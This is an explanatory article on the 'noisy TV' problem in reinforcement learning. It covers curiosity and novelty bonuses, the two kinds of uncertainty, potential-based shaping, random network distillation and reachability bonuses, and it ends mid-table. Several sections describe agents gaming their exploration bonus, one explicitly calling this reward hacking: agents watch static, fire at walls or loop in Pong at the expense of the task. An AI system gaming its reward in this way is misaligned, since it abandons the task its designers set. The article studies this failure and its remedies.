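# When unpredictable but irrelevant observations derail learning agents

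## How learning agents depend on prediction

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. Researchers have trained such agents to play video games and control robots. Many agents also learn to predict what they will observe next. Some use their predictions to practise in simulation, and others receive extra reward for reaching situations they predict badly. Prediction is attractive because the agent can learn from observations at every step, whereas reward may come once in thousands of steps.

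Relying on prediction also creates a weakness. Some of what an agent observes stays unpredictable however long it watches, like static on a television screen, and much of what it observes has no bearing on its task. An agent can spend its time watching the static, or fill its model with irrelevant details. Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, trace the problem with static to work from 1991 and still consider it open.

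### Observation, action and reward

*Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) describes an agent and its environment interacting in a loop. At step $t$, the agent has an internal state $z_t$, a summary of what it has seen so far. A rule called the policy, $\pi$, turns that state into an action $a_t$, or into probabilities over the possible actions. The environment returns a new observation $o_{t+1}$ and a reward $r_t$, a single number. The agent updates its internal state with the observation and acts again. The policy is often a neural network, in which case learning means adjusting the network's weights so that actions followed by more reward become more likely.

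The agent needs an internal state because one observation rarely contains everything that matters. In Murphy's maze example, the agent sees only what is in front of it, so the same image of a door could belong to many places, each of which may require a different move. When the observation reveals the full state, the problem is called a Markov decision process (MDP), in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and the action. When the agent has to infer the state from partial or noisy views, the process is called "partially observable".

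A good move may pay off only much later, so the agent does not maximise the next reward. It maximises the return, the sum of the rewards to come, in which later rewards count for less:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma\, r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \cdots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 now if it is 15 steps away and 0.84 if it is 17 steps away, so the agent has a reason to take the shorter route. With $\gamma = 0$, the agent considers only the next reward. Murphy also interprets $1-\gamma$ as the probability that the interaction ends at the next step, which makes $1/(1-\gamma)$ a rough planning horizon. For example, an agent that acts ten times a second with $\gamma = 0.95$ plans about two seconds ahead.

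Experimenters usually score a trained agent by adding up its undiscounted reward over an episode, which is one run of the task from start to finish. This sum is also a return, and most comparisons between agents use it.

### Why rare rewards defeat random exploration

An agent that always takes the action it currently rates highest never finds out whether another would have been better. The usual fix is to add some randomness. For example, under the $\epsilon$-greedy rule, the agent takes its top-rated action with probability $1-\epsilon$ and otherwise picks an action at random. Osband, Van Roy and colleagues call this kind of random exploration "dithering" in *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (2017).

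Dithering can work when rewards are frequent, but in many tasks they are sparse. A maze gives a reward only at the exit, and a robot arm receives one only after a long sequence of correct movements. Until its first success, the agent receives no reward and has no grounds for preferring one action to another. *Search Inspired Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes such an agent as wandering aimlessly or settling into familiar behaviour that brings no reward.

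*Efficient exploration with Double Uncertain Value Networks* (2017) illustrates this problem with a chain of $N$ states. In each state, one of two actions moves the agent a step along the chain, and only the last state carries a reward. An agent without any reward information chooses at random, so it makes the $N-1$ correct choices in a row with probability $2^{-(N-1)}$. On average it needs $2^{N-1}$ episodes to reach the end once, and this number doubles with each added state.

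DeepSea, a standard test of exploration, poses the same difficulty on an $N$ by $N$ grid. The agent starts in the top-left corner and drops one row per step while moving a column left or right. It reaches the treasure only if it moves right at every step. In the version in *Space-sampled Value Decay* (2026), the action that moves the agent right varies at random from cell to cell but stays fixed between episodes, so repeating one action does not help. A random policy finds the treasure with probability $2^{-N}$ per episode. *Bayesian Neural Networks via Dirichlet Process Priors on the Data-Generating Distribution* (2026) estimates that this takes about $10^6$ episodes for $N=20$ and $10^{15}$ for $N=50$. At a thousand episodes a second, the larger grid would take more than 30,000 years.

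Yet that larger grid has only 2,500 cells, and the agent can reach only about half of them. An agent that kept track of where it had been and headed for unvisited cells would finish quickly. Osband and colleagues say dithering is wasteful because it ignores uncertainty, so the agent keeps retrying actions that it already has good reason to think are inferior. They argue that efficient learning requires *deep exploration*, in which the agent also considers what an action will let it learn later. Such an agent may accept several losing steps in a row to reach something informative.

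### The exploration bonus

One popular way to supply direction is to let the agent generate a reward of its own for exploring and add it to the reward for the task:

$$\text{total reward} = \text{task reward} + \beta \times \text{exploration bonus}$$

The task reward comes from the environment, while the agent computes the exploration bonus itself at every step. The weight $\beta$ sets how much the bonus counts. Much of the literature calls the task reward extrinsic and the bonus intrinsic. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) describe the bonus as bridging the gaps between sparse task rewards by guiding the agent through the environment until it reaches the next one.

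The simplest bonus depends on how often the agent has visited a state. If the bonus is $1/\sqrt{n}$ on the $n$-th visit, the agent gets 1 on its first visit and 0.1 on its hundredth. On the chain, an agent that has reached the fifth state a hundred times and the sixth only once has a reason to go back to the sixth, and from there to the seventh, long before it has seen any task reward. Another common bonus is the error of a network that learns to predict what follows from each action. This error tends to be larger where the agent has spent less time.

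Both designs rely on the bonus fading as the agent learns about its surroundings. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that a bonus that persists changes the problem the agent is solving, so the best policy for the sum of the bonus and the task reward may differ from the best policy for the task. Hand-written extra rewards carry a similar risk. In Murphy's example, a football-playing agent that earns a small reward for touching the ball may learn to touch it repeatedly without trying to win.

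Discounting can lead an agent to prefer a small, persistent bonus to a larger but distant task reward. Suppose $\gamma = 0.99$ and some source yields a bonus of 0.01, after weighting by $\beta$, at every step forever. The discounted value of that bonus is $0.01/(1-0.99) = 1$, while a task reward of 1 that is a hundred steps away is worth only 0.37. Ignoring any bonus the agent would collect on the way to the task reward, staying with the source has the higher discounted return.

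### Encoders, latent states and world models

Unlike agents on the chain or in DeepSea, a robot with a camera cannot read its position directly from its observations. One colour image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, most of them redundant. Designers therefore put an encoder in front of the policy. This network compresses each observation into a much shorter list of numbers, the latent state, which has about a thousand entries in a typical case that Murphy describes. According to *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a good compression lets the policy learn from fewer interactions and makes it less likely to overfit to noisy, high-dimensional input.

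The encoder has to learn what information to keep, and reward alone provides little to learn from. Reward is one number per step, and in a sparse task it is almost always zero. But each new image gives a network thousands of values to check its predictions against, whether or not the agent has earned any reward. So designers commonly train agents that see images to predict as well as to collect reward.

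Prediction also yields something that the agent can use directly. A world model is a learned model of what follows from the current state and an action, and with one, as *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) explains, an agent can generate experience without acting in the real environment. Murphy sets out how this works in Dreamer, a widely used family of such agents:

1. The encoder takes the current image $o_t$, together with a running memory $h_t$, and produces the latent state $z_t$.
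2. A sequence model combines the memory, the latent state and the chosen action into the next memory, $h_{t+1}$.
3. From $h_{t+1}$ alone, before the next image arrives, a predictor estimates the next latent state.
4. A decoder tries to redraw the image from the latent state and the memory, and a further network predicts the reward.

Apart from the reward term, the training loss in Murphy's simplified account is

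$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_t \Big[ -w_o \ln D(o_t \mid z_t, h_t) \; + \; w_z\, \mathrm{KL}\big(E(z_t \mid h_t, o_t)\,\|\,P(z_t \mid h_t)\big) \Big]$$

where $w_o$ and $w_z$ are weights. The first term is large when the decoder $D$ redraws the image badly. Training a model to lower it is known as reconstruction. The second term compares the latent state that the encoder $E$ infers after seeing the image with the one that the predictor $P$ expected beforehand; KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two probability distributions are and equals zero when they coincide. Once the model is good enough, the policy can practise in imagination: it picks an action, the world model supplies the next latent state and a reward, and no real robot has to move.

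The reconstruction term covers every pixel of the image, whether the pixel belongs to the object the robot should grasp or to the wall behind it, and does not depend on the task.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

A prediction can fail for two reasons. One is aleatoric uncertainty, which is unpredictability in the environment itself and which more data does not remove. Someone who knows that a coin is fair will still guess wrong half the time, no matter how many tosses they watch. The other is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from ignorance and which more data can remove. The contents of an unopened box are already settled, so someone who doesn't know what they are can find out by looking inside. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) traces the terms to *alea*, Latin for the rolling of dice, and *episteme*, Greek for knowledge.

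A situation can involve both uncertainty that more data would reduce and randomness that it would not. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) gives the example of an unfamiliar coin that may or may not be biased. An observer learns a lot about the bias from the first flips. For a roughly fair coin, the uncertainty in the estimated bias falls from about 16 percentage points either way after ten flips to less than 2 after a thousand, but the next flip is still just as random.

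*Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) treats the distinction between the two kinds of uncertainty as relative to a model and a context. Someone who knew the exact physical state of a coin in the air could predict its landing better than chance, so part of the uncertainty about the toss would be epistemic. For an agent, the context includes its sensors. If a video game draws its random events from a pseudo-random generator, an agent that sees only the screen cannot predict them, but a program that could read the generator's internal state could predict them all.

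Whether more data reduces an agent's uncertainty also depends on which data the agent can get. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) argues against defining epistemic uncertainty as whatever more data removes, and gives a small counterexample. A learner sees only examples of one type, whose labels are fair coin flips. Examples of a second type all share one label, set in advance by a single hidden coin toss. No amount of data of the first type reveals that label, but one example of the second type does. This matters for exploration because an agent's actions determine which data it collects, and it may never take the actions that would resolve its uncertainty.

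### Noise that attracts and detail that crowds out

The noisy-TV problem, named after an experiment with a television in a simulated maze, arises when a bonus rewards an agent for seeking noise. A bonus for prediction error is supposed to mark places where the agent still has something to learn, but either kind of uncertainty can cause a large error. Epistemic uncertainty shrinks as the agent learns, and the bonus shrinks with it, but aleatoric uncertainty remains, so a source of noise can keep rewarding the agent for as long as it stays there. The problem is not limited to agents that learn badly. Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026) proved in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* that even the policies that maximise certain bonuses choose a display of known randomness over an inspection that would answer an open question.

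Visual distractors can cause problems even without an exploration bonus. A distractor is a part of the observation that is irrelevant to the task, such as clouds drifting behind a robot arm. A reconstruction objective makes the model store the clouds because the decoder needs that information to redraw them, and a model of limited size may then leave out a small object that the policy needs. The agent may go to all the right places and still act badly because its latent state lacks the information that matters there.

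Either failure can occur without the other. Suppose $\beta$ is zero and a robot learns from frequent task reward while a film plays on the wall behind it. The film takes up room in the latent state even if it is a short loop that the model learns to predict perfectly, so that there is neither noise nor a bonus for seeking it. Conversely, suppose an agent reads its position in a maze as two exact coordinates and can press a button that shows a random digit. It has no images to compress, and its model is large enough to represent everything, including the fact that all ten digits are equally likely. An agent rewarded for prediction error still receives a bonus at every press.

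These problems can also occur together. If the exploration bonus is the error in predicting raw pixels, a flickering screen attracts the agent, and its encoder then trains on the images the agent collects there.

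## Why a reward for surprise leads an agent to noise

An agent that presses a button for random digits can collect a bonus at every press, and the reason lies in how designers define surprise. Before each new observation arrives, the agent's world model assigns a probability to every observation that could follow. The bonus measures how improbable the actual one was:

$$b_t = -\log_2 p(o_{t+1} \mid o_t, a_t)$$

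The agent gets no reward for an outcome to which the model gave probability 1. It gets 1 bit for an outcome with probability 1/2 and 8 bits for one with probability 1/256.

Networks that predict images rarely list a probability for every possible picture. They output a single guess, $f(o_t, a_t)$, and the designer uses the squared distance between guess and outcome as the bonus. Burda and colleagues, who tested such agents in 54 environments, treat this as the same formula with an added assumption, namely that outcomes scatter around the guess in a bell curve of fixed width $\sigma$:

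$$-\ln p(o_{t+1} \mid o_t, a_t) = \frac{\|o_{t+1} - f(o_t, a_t)\|^2}{2\sigma^2} + \text{constant}$$

### The part that learning does not remove

Let $P$ be the true probabilities of the next observation and $p$ the model's. Writing $-\log_2 p$ as $-\log_2 P + \log_2 (P/p)$, and averaging over what actually happens, splits the expected bonus in two:

$$\mathbb{E}_{o \sim P}\big[-\log_2 p(o)\big] = \underbrace{-\sum_o P(o)\log_2 P(o)}_{\text{entropy of } P} \; + \; \underbrace{\sum_o P(o)\log_2 \frac{P(o)}{p(o)}}_{\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,p)}$$

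The KL term falls to zero as the model approaches the truth, but the entropy is a property of the environment, so learning doesn't change it. If a model expects a fair coin to land heads 90% of the time, the average surprise is 1.74 bits per toss, of which 0.74 comes from the model's mistake and 1 from the coin. Once training removes the 0.74, the model is perfect, but the agent still receives a reward of 1 bit per toss for as long as it keeps tossing. Burda and colleagues conclude more generally that an agent with a perfect model will seek out the transitions with the highest entropy.

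Squared error behaves the same way, except that the error that remains is the variance of the outcome instead of its entropy. The two measures can rank sources of noise in opposite orders. Suppose one screen of 84 by 84 pixels turns all black (0) or all white (1) at random. The best single guess is mid-grey, which is wrong by 0.5 on each of the 7,056 pixels, so every change of the screen produces a squared error of 1,764. A second screen is fixed except for eight pixels, each of which turns black or white at random, independently of the others. Its squared error is only 2, but it has 256 equally likely pictures and so 8 bits of entropy, compared with 1 bit for the first screen. An agent rewarded for bits of surprise therefore goes to the second screen, while an agent rewarded for squared pixel error goes to the first.

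### One button against ten rooms

Suppose a button brings up one of 256 equally likely pictures. Once the model has learned this, it gives each picture probability 1/256, and every press earns the agent a reward of 8 bits, however many times it has pressed before. With a discount factor of 0.99, pressing forever is worth $8/(1-0.99) = 800$ bits.

The same building has ten other rooms that the agent has never seen. For each room, the model spreads its probability evenly over 256 possible layouts, so the agent's first look also earns 8 bits. The layout doesn't change, so once the model has stored it, the model predicts it perfectly and later visits earn nothing. The agent can earn at most 80 bits from all ten rooms, even without discounting.

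The button's advantage grows with the distance to a new room. To reach a room ten steps away, the agent gives up ten presses, worth 76 bits after discounting, and gets about 7 bits. Adding more rooms would not help much. An endless corridor with a new room every ten steps is worth about 84 bits at most, and a corridor would match the button only if it had a new room at every step.

Adding a task reward does not necessarily solve this problem. With $\beta = 0.01$, the button is still worth 8, while an exit that gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode is worth at most 1. Pressing the button remains the best policy, and a better learning algorithm would find it sooner.

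### Schmidhuber's curious controller

The idea of rewarding an agent for prediction errors dates from a 1990 technical report by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, who then presented it at a conference on simulated adaptive behaviour in *A possibility for implementing curiosity and boredom in model-building neural controllers* (Schmidhuber, 1991). The system pairs a world model with a controller, which chooses the actions. The model trains to reduce its errors, and the controller earns a reward whenever the model makes one. The design relies on the errors going away. When the controller provokes a situation that the model predicts badly, the model trains on it and improves, the reward shrinks, and the controller gets "bored" and moves on.

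In a world with randomness, the model keeps making errors about the random parts, so the controller keeps earning reward there even though the model can't be expected to improve. Schmidhuber (1991) soon described this problem in *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* and proposed rewarding learning progress, the fall in the error, instead of the error itself. Schmidhuber (2005) later wrote in *Self-Motivated Development Through Rewards for Predictor Errors / Improvements* that the first version had "implicitly and optimistically assumed" that the predictor would improve wherever its error was high.

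The example of an agent in front of a screen came later, in *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention* (2007), which compares an agent that watches white noise with one that always stays in the dark. The first can never compress its data and the second can compress it trivially, and neither discovers anything. An agent with the 1990 design would avoid the dark but keep watching the noise. In *Unsupervised Minimax*, Schmidhuber (2019) still considers that design a fine exploration strategy for many deterministic environments.

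### A television in a maze

In 2018 Burda and colleagues tested the thought experiment in a nine-room maze built with the Unity game engine. The agent started in the room farthest from the goal and could move forward, turn 15 degrees left or right, or do nothing. It received a reward of 1 on reaching the goal and 0 otherwise. Agents that learned from this reward alone did not reach the goal in any trial. Those that also received a bonus for prediction error typically learned to reach it every time.

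The researchers then put a television in the maze and gave the agent one more action, which switched the set to a random channel. They tested two versions of the bonus, both based on predicting features of the image rather than raw pixels. One used features from a network with fixed random weights, and the other used inverse-dynamics features, which a network learns by inferring the agent's action from successive images. The television drastically slowed learning in both versions, but with long enough training, some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently.

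Retellings can easily omit that last finding. Savinov and Lillicrap (2018), in *Curiosity and Procrastination in Reinforcement Learning*, write that such an agent would eventually stay in front of the television forever. The reward calculation for the button supports them, but it assumes an agent that already follows the best policy for its total reward. An agent in training still acts partly at random, so it sometimes leaves the television and reaches the goal, and each success makes it more likely to head for the exit again. This is a plausible explanation of the late successes, though Burda and colleagues did not test it. Their evidence is also thin, since it comes from one maze with one television, and their curves generally average three runs.

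The researchers built the maze because they had not seen the effect in any of their games. On 48 Atari games, agents that learned from the bonus alone, with no task reward, scored higher than a randomly acting agent in 75% of games with inverse-dynamics features and in 70% with random features. Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break a wall of bricks, may explain why. Each broken brick leaves a more complicated pattern for the model to predict, while losing the last life brings back the opening screen, which the model predicts well. An agent that seeks prediction errors therefore keeps the ball in play and scores points on the way. In some games, though, pursuing the bonus did not keep raising the score. In Pong, the agent's episodes grew longer while its score levelled off, because it was maximising bounces instead of points.

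Burda and colleagues attribute the bonus's success on Atari games to game designers, who arrange games so that interesting new situations and points tend to come together. Atari games also give the player few ways to produce randomness at will. Success on these games is therefore weak evidence of how the same bonus would perform in a noisy setting, such as a busy street.

### Noise that is always there and noise on demand

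Noise attracts an agent only if some choices yield more of it than others. Suppose every camera image flickers regardless of what the agent does, adding $H$ bits of surprise at each step. Every policy's return then rises by the same amount, $H/(1-\gamma)$, and the best policy stays the same. This can change if episodes can end, because a constant bonus per step gives the agent a reason to prolong the episode, and to avoid the goal if reaching it ends the episode. Burda and colleagues mention that a flat reward of 1 for every step the agent stays alive is enough for a high score in Breakout.

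An agent rewarded for surprise gets a bonus for standing in a room where a television plays static. This can be called state noise, because it depends on where the agent is. Schmidhuber's white-noise screen is an example. The agent has to find the screen first, and it loses the bonus when it leaves.

In the Unity maze, the agent itself triggered the randomness by changing the television channel. Savinov and Lillicrap describe a similar television with a remote control and a limited number of channels. Even after the agent has seen every show, it cannot predict which one the next press will bring up. Such action-triggered noise makes one action more rewarding than the others. If the agent carries the remote, the reward for pressing it competes in every room with the reward for moving somewhere new. Burda and colleagues observe that such an agent can reward itself without making any progress.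 One remedy, a filter that discards whatever the agent cannot influence, removes a television that plays by itself but not one that responds to the remote.

### Noise that exists only for the agent

An agent does not need a random environment to get stuck. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, the paper that introduced a novelty bonus of that name, list four reasons why a prediction can fail:

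- The model has seen too few similar examples.
- The outcome is random.
- The model lacks some necessary information, or its class of functions is too simple for the outcome.
- Training fails to find the best predictor that the model could represent.

Only the first is a good reason to explore. All of them pay the same bonus.

A weak model can keep the bonus from disappearing even when nothing is random. Suppose the button now steps through its 256 pictures in a fixed, scrambled order, so that each picture determines the next. A model with room to store all 256 successors learns the order in one full cycle, and the bonus falls to zero. A model with room for only 128 successors predicts half of the presses perfectly. On the other half, the best it can do is spread its probability evenly over the 128 remaining pictures, which gives a surprise of 7 bits. The bonus therefore averages 3.5 bits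 per press indefinitely. At a discount factor of 0.99, that totals about 350 bits, more than four times the value of the ten rooms. Hidden information has the same effect. If the picture depends on a clock inside the button that the agent cannot see, the bonus may stay at 8 bits even with a very large model.

Something similar happened in DMLab, a set of 3D environments that gives the agent a gadget like a laser gun. Savinov, Raichuk and colleagues (2018), in *Episodic Curiosity through Reachability*, trained agents to find a goal in randomly generated mazes, where the gadget is useless. The agents with a prediction-error bonus learned to fire it persistently at the walls. Savinov and Lillicrap explain that an agent could in theory predict the mark a shot leaves, but doing so seems to take more knowledge of physics than a standard agent has. This is stronger evidence than the television in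 one respect, because nobody put the gadget there to trap a curious agent.

A larger model or a better camera could stop the agent from shooting at walls, but neither would help with a truly random television. An agent that looks only at the size of its prediction error can't tell the two cases apart.

### The noisy TV as reward hacking

*BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2024) classifies the noisy TV as reward hacking, in which an agent settles on behaviour that maximises the sum of task reward and bonus at the expense of the task reward. On this view, the problem is the bonus, since the learning algorithm works as intended.

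To show what is wrong with the bonus, they use a Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process, or BAMDP. Its state combines the agent's situation $s$ with the whole history $h$ of what the agent has observed, so that learning something counts as moving to a new state. The best achievable return from such a state splits into two parts:

$$V^*(s, h) = \underbrace{V^*(s, h) - V^*(s, h_0)}_{\text{value of information}} + \underbrace{V^*(s, h_0)}_{\text{value of opportunity}}$$

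where $h_0$ is the history at the start. The value of information is the extra return that an ideal learner could get because of what it has observed. Searching an empty part of a maze has positive value of information, since the goal must then lie in the part that remains. Watching television adds to the history, but if none of it helps with the task, its value of information is zero. Prediction error pays for it all the same.

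Their remedy builds on potential-based shaping, which Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell analysed in 1999. The designer chooses a potential $\phi$, a score for how desirable each state is, and pays the agent for changes in the score:

$$F = \gamma\,\phi(s') - \phi(s)$$

Along any infinite path, the discounted potential-based rewards sum to $-\phi(s_0)$, which is the same for every policy. For example, let the potential be 8 in front of the television and 0 elsewhere, with $\gamma = 0.99$. The agent receives 7.92 for walking up to the television and loses 0.08 on every further step there. The discounted losses add up to exactly 7.92, so an agent that stays forever gains nothing.

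Lidayan and colleagues let the potential $\phi$ depend on the whole history $h_t$, so that it can reward the agent for what it has found out as well as for where it is. One of the two results they prove concerns meta-learning, in which an outer program searches for a good learning algorithm and only the outer program receives the bonus. Any bonus of the form $\gamma\phi(h_t) - \phi(h_{t-1})$ leaves the best learning algorithm unchanged, and no other form of bonus guarantees this in every environment.

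The other result covers ordinary reinforcement learning and also requires that the potential have an upper limit and never fall during training. Over an episode of $N$ steps that begins at training step $t$, the added rewards sum to $\gamma^N \phi(h_{t+N}) - \phi(h_t)$. The agent's choice of policy affects only the first term. Under these conditions the potential must level off, so after enough training the first term differs between policies by at most some small $\epsilon$. From then on, a policy that maximises the combined reward comes within $\epsilon$ of the best possible task return.

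Raw prediction error fails the second condition because it rises when the agent turns to the television and falls when the agent looks away. If a designer used it as the potential, the agent would gain reward by ending each episode in front of the screen. In eight-step episodes with $\gamma = 0.95$, 66% of the final potential remains after discounting.

Lidayan and colleagues tested a converted bonus in a small world of eight states in a row. The agent started at one end, and the only task reward was at the other. In two states near the start, a "watch TV" action moved the agent to one of those two states at random. When the ordinary prediction-error bonus had a high enough weight, a simple learning agent reliably ended up watching TV and earned almost no task reward. The researchers then replaced the bonus with two potentials. One was the error of a frozen model on the current state, which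 rewards the agent for reaching unfamiliar places. The other was the learning model's best accuracy so far on a fixed set of transitions. In 20 runs, agents with this version did not get stuck and found the task reward faster than agents with no bonus.

The test illustrates the theorem better than it demonstrates a working method. The researchers set the frozen model's errors by hand, at 0 in the starting state, 1 in the next three and 3 in the four farthest, so the potential rose towards the reward. They call the conversion straightforward but admit that it is manual.

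The theorem also doesn't establish how long the agent will take to leave. Suppose the potential is the number of different pictures the agent has seen on the 256-picture screen. This number never falls and cannot exceed 256, so it meets both conditions, yet the agent needs about 1,570 presses on average to see every picture. With a million pictures, it would need about 14 million. The agent would leave eventually, but it might use up all its training time first.

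A safe bonus can also fail to help an agent learn. In Mountain Car, a standard test in which a car must rock back and forth in a valley to build up enough speed to climb out, directly rewarding distance from the bottom led agents to avoid the goal and collect more of the bonus. Turning that distance into a potential removed the problem but did not help the agents learn. A potential based on the greatest distance reached so far did help. Both potentials are safe: the 1999 result covers the first because it depends only on the car's position, and the new theorem covers the second because it never falls. Knowing that both were safe did not show which would help, so the researchers had to work out for themselves which one measured something useful.

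The guarantee also depends on having a task. Burda and colleagues trained most of their agents with no task reward. Without one, every policy has a task return of zero, so every policy is optimal, including one that watches television forever.

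## Why seeking novelty does not solve the problem

A designer might reward novelty instead of surprise to keep an agent from fixating on a noisy television. Researchers often use the two words more or less interchangeably, as Barto, Mirolli and Baldassarre (2013) point out in *Novelty or Surprise?*, but they mean different things. After a hundred tosses of a fair coin, neither heads nor tails is novel, but the next toss still carries 1 bit of surprise. An observation can also be novel without being surprising. In *Novelty is not surprise*, Xu, Modirshanechi and colleagues (2021) give the example of seeing your kitchen without its fridge when you already knew that your flatmate had sent it away for repair.

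Unlike surprise, novelty depends only on how often the agent has met an observation, so an agent can measure it without predicting anything.

### Counting visits

Suppose an agent pressing the button with 256 pictures gets a count bonus of $1/\sqrt{n}$ the $n$-th time it sees an observation. After 25,600 presses, it has seen each picture about 100 times and the bonus has fallen to 0.1, while an agent rewarded for surprise still gets 8 bits per press. With a discount factor of 0.99, the next ten presses are worth 0.96 to the agent with the count bonus, and a first look at a room ten steps away is worth 0.91. The room becomes the better choice after about 28,000 presses.

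So an agent with the count bonus does eventually leave this television, but only after many presses. With a million pictures, the same calculation gives more than 100 million presses.

If the television never repeats a picture, the agent never leaves it. Every picture has $n=1$, so every press gives a bonus of 1, and pressing forever has a value of 100. Such a television is easy to build, because a screen of 84 by 84 pixels, each black or white at random, has more than $10^{2000}$ possible pictures.

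Raw counts also stop working when every observation contains noise. *Episodic Novelty Through Temporal Distance* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested NovelD, a bonus that rewards only the first visit to a state within an episode. The task was a grid puzzle where the agent must find a key and open a door. NovelD did well until the researchers added a little random noise to every observation, then failed completely. Since no two observations were identical, every step counted as a first visit, and the bonus no longer favoured new places over old ones.

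Some definitions of novelty don't fade even when pictures repeat. Xu and colleagues measure how rare a state is relative to everything else the agent has seen:

$$N(s) = -\log_2 \frac{n(s)+1}{t+K}$$

Here $t$ is the total number of observations so far and $K$ is the number of states. The base of the logarithm is unspecified; base 2 gives bits. If an agent only presses the 256-picture button, it sees each picture 1/256 of the time, so the novelty settles at 8 bits per press, the same as the surprise. If an agent instead spends half its time evenly across eight ordinary states and half evenly across fifty random images, each ordinary state has a novelty of 4 bits and each random image 6.6 bits, and the gap does not close with more time.

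People seem to be drawn in a similar way. In *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments* (Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues, 2025), 57 participants clicked through a network of 58 images in search of goals worth 2, 3 or 4 Swiss francs. At one image, one of the three buttons led to a random image from a set of fifty. At each of those fifty, two of the three buttons led to another random image from the set. Participants who had found only the 2-franc goal kept returning to these images, and their searches did not get shorter over the remaining rounds. They had some reason to keep looking, since they knew better goals existed, but some participants who had already found the 4-franc goal went back too. A model of novelty-seeking explained the participants' choices better than models of surprise-seeking or information-seeking.

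### Random network distillation

An agent with a camera needs some way to tell that two slightly different images show the same thing. Random network distillation, the novelty bonus that Burda and colleagues introduced in 2018, gets this from the way neural networks generalise:

1. The designer creates a *target* network $f$ with random weights and never trains it. It turns each observation into a list of numbers, which serves as an arbitrary code for that observation.
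2. A second network, the *predictor* $\hat f$, trains on the observations that the agent collects to output the same code as the target.
3. The bonus is the predictor's remaining error, $\|\hat f(o) - f(o)\|^2$.

The predictor does well on observations like those it has trained on and badly on others, so its error is a rough inverse count of similar observations seen in training. Burda and colleagues tested this by training a predictor on images of handwritten digits, mostly zeros, with a varying number of examples of one other digit. Its error on unseen examples of that digit fell as the number of training examples rose.

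Surprise requires a world model to predict which picture the button will bring up next. In this method, the predictor receives the picture and only has to output its code, which is always the same for the same picture. On the 256-picture button, it can learn all 256 codes, and the bonus then disappears.

Predicting this code removes two of the four sources of prediction error that Burda and colleagues list. The first is random outcomes, because the code depends only on the observation. The second is missing information or too simple a model, because the designer can give the predictor an architecture able to represent the target exactly. Error from a lack of similar examples remains, as it should, but so does error from failures of training.

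In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, where the player searches a pyramid full of locked doors, Burda and colleagues compared an agent that had the new bonus with one that differed only in having to predict the code of the *next* observation. The first averaged 8,152 points and the second 400, while an agent with no bonus reached 2,497. The second agent had settled at the boundary between two rooms, which acted as an unintended noisy television because the game sometimes repeated the player's previous action at random, so the agent could not predict whether one more step would take it across.

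Once the agent with the new bonus had collected the points it knew how to get, it kept jumping back and forth over a moving skull. Burda and colleagues suggest that such moments stay rare in the agent's experience because they are dangerous and hard to reach, which would keep the bonus high.

Static that never repeats brings the original problem back. The predictor can learn the code of each frame it sees, but the static keeps producing random new frames, and the predictor has always seen too few similar ones to know their codes.

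The bonus on static might still fade if the predictor learned the target's rule rather than individual codes. Suppose the target only computed weighted sums of the 7,056 pixels. After 7,056 independent frames of static, the predictor could work out every weight and copy the target exactly. The bonus would then be zero for static, but also for every room the agent had never entered. Burda and colleagues rely on ordinary training not to find such a copy. The predictor's limited generalisation keeps the bonus from vanishing in unexplored rooms, so it can also keep the bonus from vanishing in front of static. How quickly the bonus fades there depends on the networks. *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) lists two serious drawbacks of the method: it needs a suitable random initialisation, and its bonus disappears over time as the predictor adapts.

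Researchers still use the method. *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (2026) calls it a strong exploration method and attributes its success to a simple form of optimism about unfamiliar states. *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR* (2026) applies it to a language model learning to solve mathematics problems, using the model's internal activations in place of images.

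### Counting only what takes effort to reach

An agent can change a TV's channel in one action, however new the picture is. "Episodic Curiosity through Reachability" (Savinov et al., 2018) therefore gives a novelty bonus only for observations that are many actions away from everything in the agent's memory.

A network learns to judge distance from the agent's own experience. Pairs of observations at most five actions apart serve as examples of "near", pairs much further apart serve as examples of "far", and the network outputs a score between 0 and 1 for how likely two observations are to be near each other. During an episode, the agent keeps a memory of up to 200 past observations in compressed form. At each step it compares the current observation with all of them and takes a high score $C$ from the results (the 90th percentile, because the maximum is too sensitive to single mistakes).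 The bonus is

$$b = \alpha(\beta - C)$$

where $\alpha$ sets the scale and $\beta$ is 0.5 in episodes of fixed length. An observation that looks close to the memory ($C=0.9$) costs the agent $0.4\alpha$, and one that looks distant ($C=0.1$) earns it $0.4\alpha$. Only observations that earn a bonus enter the memory, which the agent wipes at the end of the episode.

Savinov and Lillicrap say the method resists television because all the shows soon end up in memory. That explanation covers a television with a limited number of channels. The distance argument also covers pictures the agent has never seen, because each is one step from the picture before it.

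Savinov and colleagues tested this by filling the lower right quarter of the agent's view with a television. The agent had two minutes to reach a goal in a random maze as often as it could, for 10 points each time. These are the average scores over 30 runs in the version where the goal was farthest from the start:

| Bonus | No television | Static changing at every step | Static changing on demand | 30 pictures, changing on demand |
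|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.6 | 8.7 | 6.1 | 6.3 |
| Prediction error | 11.2 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 4.9 |
| Reachability, network trained beforehand | 24.7 | 13.4 | 11.3 | 7.4 |
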